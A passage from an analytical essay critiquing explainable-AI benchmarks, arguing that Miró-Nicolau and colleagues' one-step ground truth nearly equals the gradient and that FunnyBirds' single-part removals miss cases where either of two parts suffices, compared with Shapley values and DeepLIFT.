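The plain gradient seems to be almost perfect and far ahead of more sophisticated methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't connect this with their definition of importance, but the definition probably explains most of it. For a small step,

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j\text{ lowered by }0.01)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

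The ground truth is therefore nearly the gradient itself, multiplied by a constant that disappears when the scores are scaled to add up to 1. We can check this on the weighted sum inside the formula. Take a row with $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=x_3=0.5$, and scale each list of importances to add up to 1:

| Definition of importance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Similarity to the one-step truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
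| Lowering by one step | 0.235 | 0.510 | 0.255 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.228 | 0.515 | 0.257 | 0.99 |
| Lowering to zero | 0.651 | 0.233 | 0.116 | 0.58 |

The sine curve is almost flat at $x_1=0.9$, so the last step up to 0.9 added very little, although $x_1$ contributes 65% of the sum. Because the sum has no interactions, lowering each feature to zero gives exactly the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. An explainer that computed them perfectly would score 0.58, close to KernelSHAP's average of 0.601. Sampling error is also unlikely to be the main reason for KernelSHAP's score, since three features have only eight combinations and it drew 25 samples.

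Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the row one step below as a baseline, though they list needing no external baseline as an advantage of their method. The choice of that row determines whether the gradient or the Shapley methods score better. Contrary to what they say, the step can also leave the grid, because a feature that is already 0 can't go lower. About 3% of the possible rows contain at least one zero.

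They describe this as the first faithful local ground truth for tables, and classify earlier synthetic benchmarks that provide a ground truth as global. But in 2021, XAI-Bench had already computed separate Shapley values for every row from the trained model's outputs. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* also proposes synthetic tables for testing local explanations.

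Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that synthetic data may miss the complexity of real applications, so their results should complement tests on real data, not replace them. Hesse and colleagues give similar advice. They tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the backgrounds and textures, but it doesn't show that they would carry over to objects without neatly separable parts.

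### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time can miss the reason for a prediction even if the data are perfect. Suppose $f=1$ when an input contains part $a$ or part $b$, and $f=0$ when it contains neither. For an input with both,

$$g_a=f(a,b)-f(b)=1-1=0,\qquad g_b=f(a,b)-f(a)=1-1=0.$$

By this measure neither part matters, although removing both would change the output to 0. The Shapley values are ½ each, as they were for the loan applicant whose debts and short credit history were each enough to get her refused. The baseline here is an empty input.

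*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small network of this kind to motivate DeepLIFT. The network's output levels off once its two inputs add up to more than 1, so the gradient is also zero. DeepLIFT's scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline, and it gives each input ½. A test based on single removals would count DeepLIFT's scores as wrong and the gradient as right.

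The problem is likely to be common in FunnyBirds. When a bird loses one part, the other four usually still identify the species. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, this should be true of about 92% of removals. In those cases, a network that had learned its training targets perfectly would give the species the same probability as before. Training on birds with missing parts makes such images normal inputs for the network, but it also teaches the network to identify species from the remaining parts.

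Hesse and colleagues measure the change in the network's raw score, which can fall while the predicted probability stays near 100%, so the parts' importances needn't all be zero. But they may be ranking the parts by small differences in score when removing any one of them wouldn't change the decision. This could be one reason the explainers' rankings agree so poorly with theirs.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. They defend this by pointing out that most explainers give each feature a single number. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which applies single removals to photographs using models further trained on pictures with missing patches, they add that there is no single correct way to simplify a model. These arguments are a fair defence of single removal as one possible definition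 of importance, but Shapley values also give each feature a single number, and they take combinations into account.

Shapley values lose information too. If a network needs both $a$ and $b$, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so single removals give (1, 1). The Shapley values are (½, ½), the same as for a network where either part is enough. Single removals are the right measure for checking whether one missing part would change the prediction, and Shapley values for dividing up the whole output.

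FunnyBirds could supply exact Shapley values without showing a network a kind of bird it had not been trained on. The five removable parts have only $2^5=32$ combinations, and the training images include birds with any number of parts missing. Running the network on all 32 versions of each of the 500 test birds would take 16,000 images.
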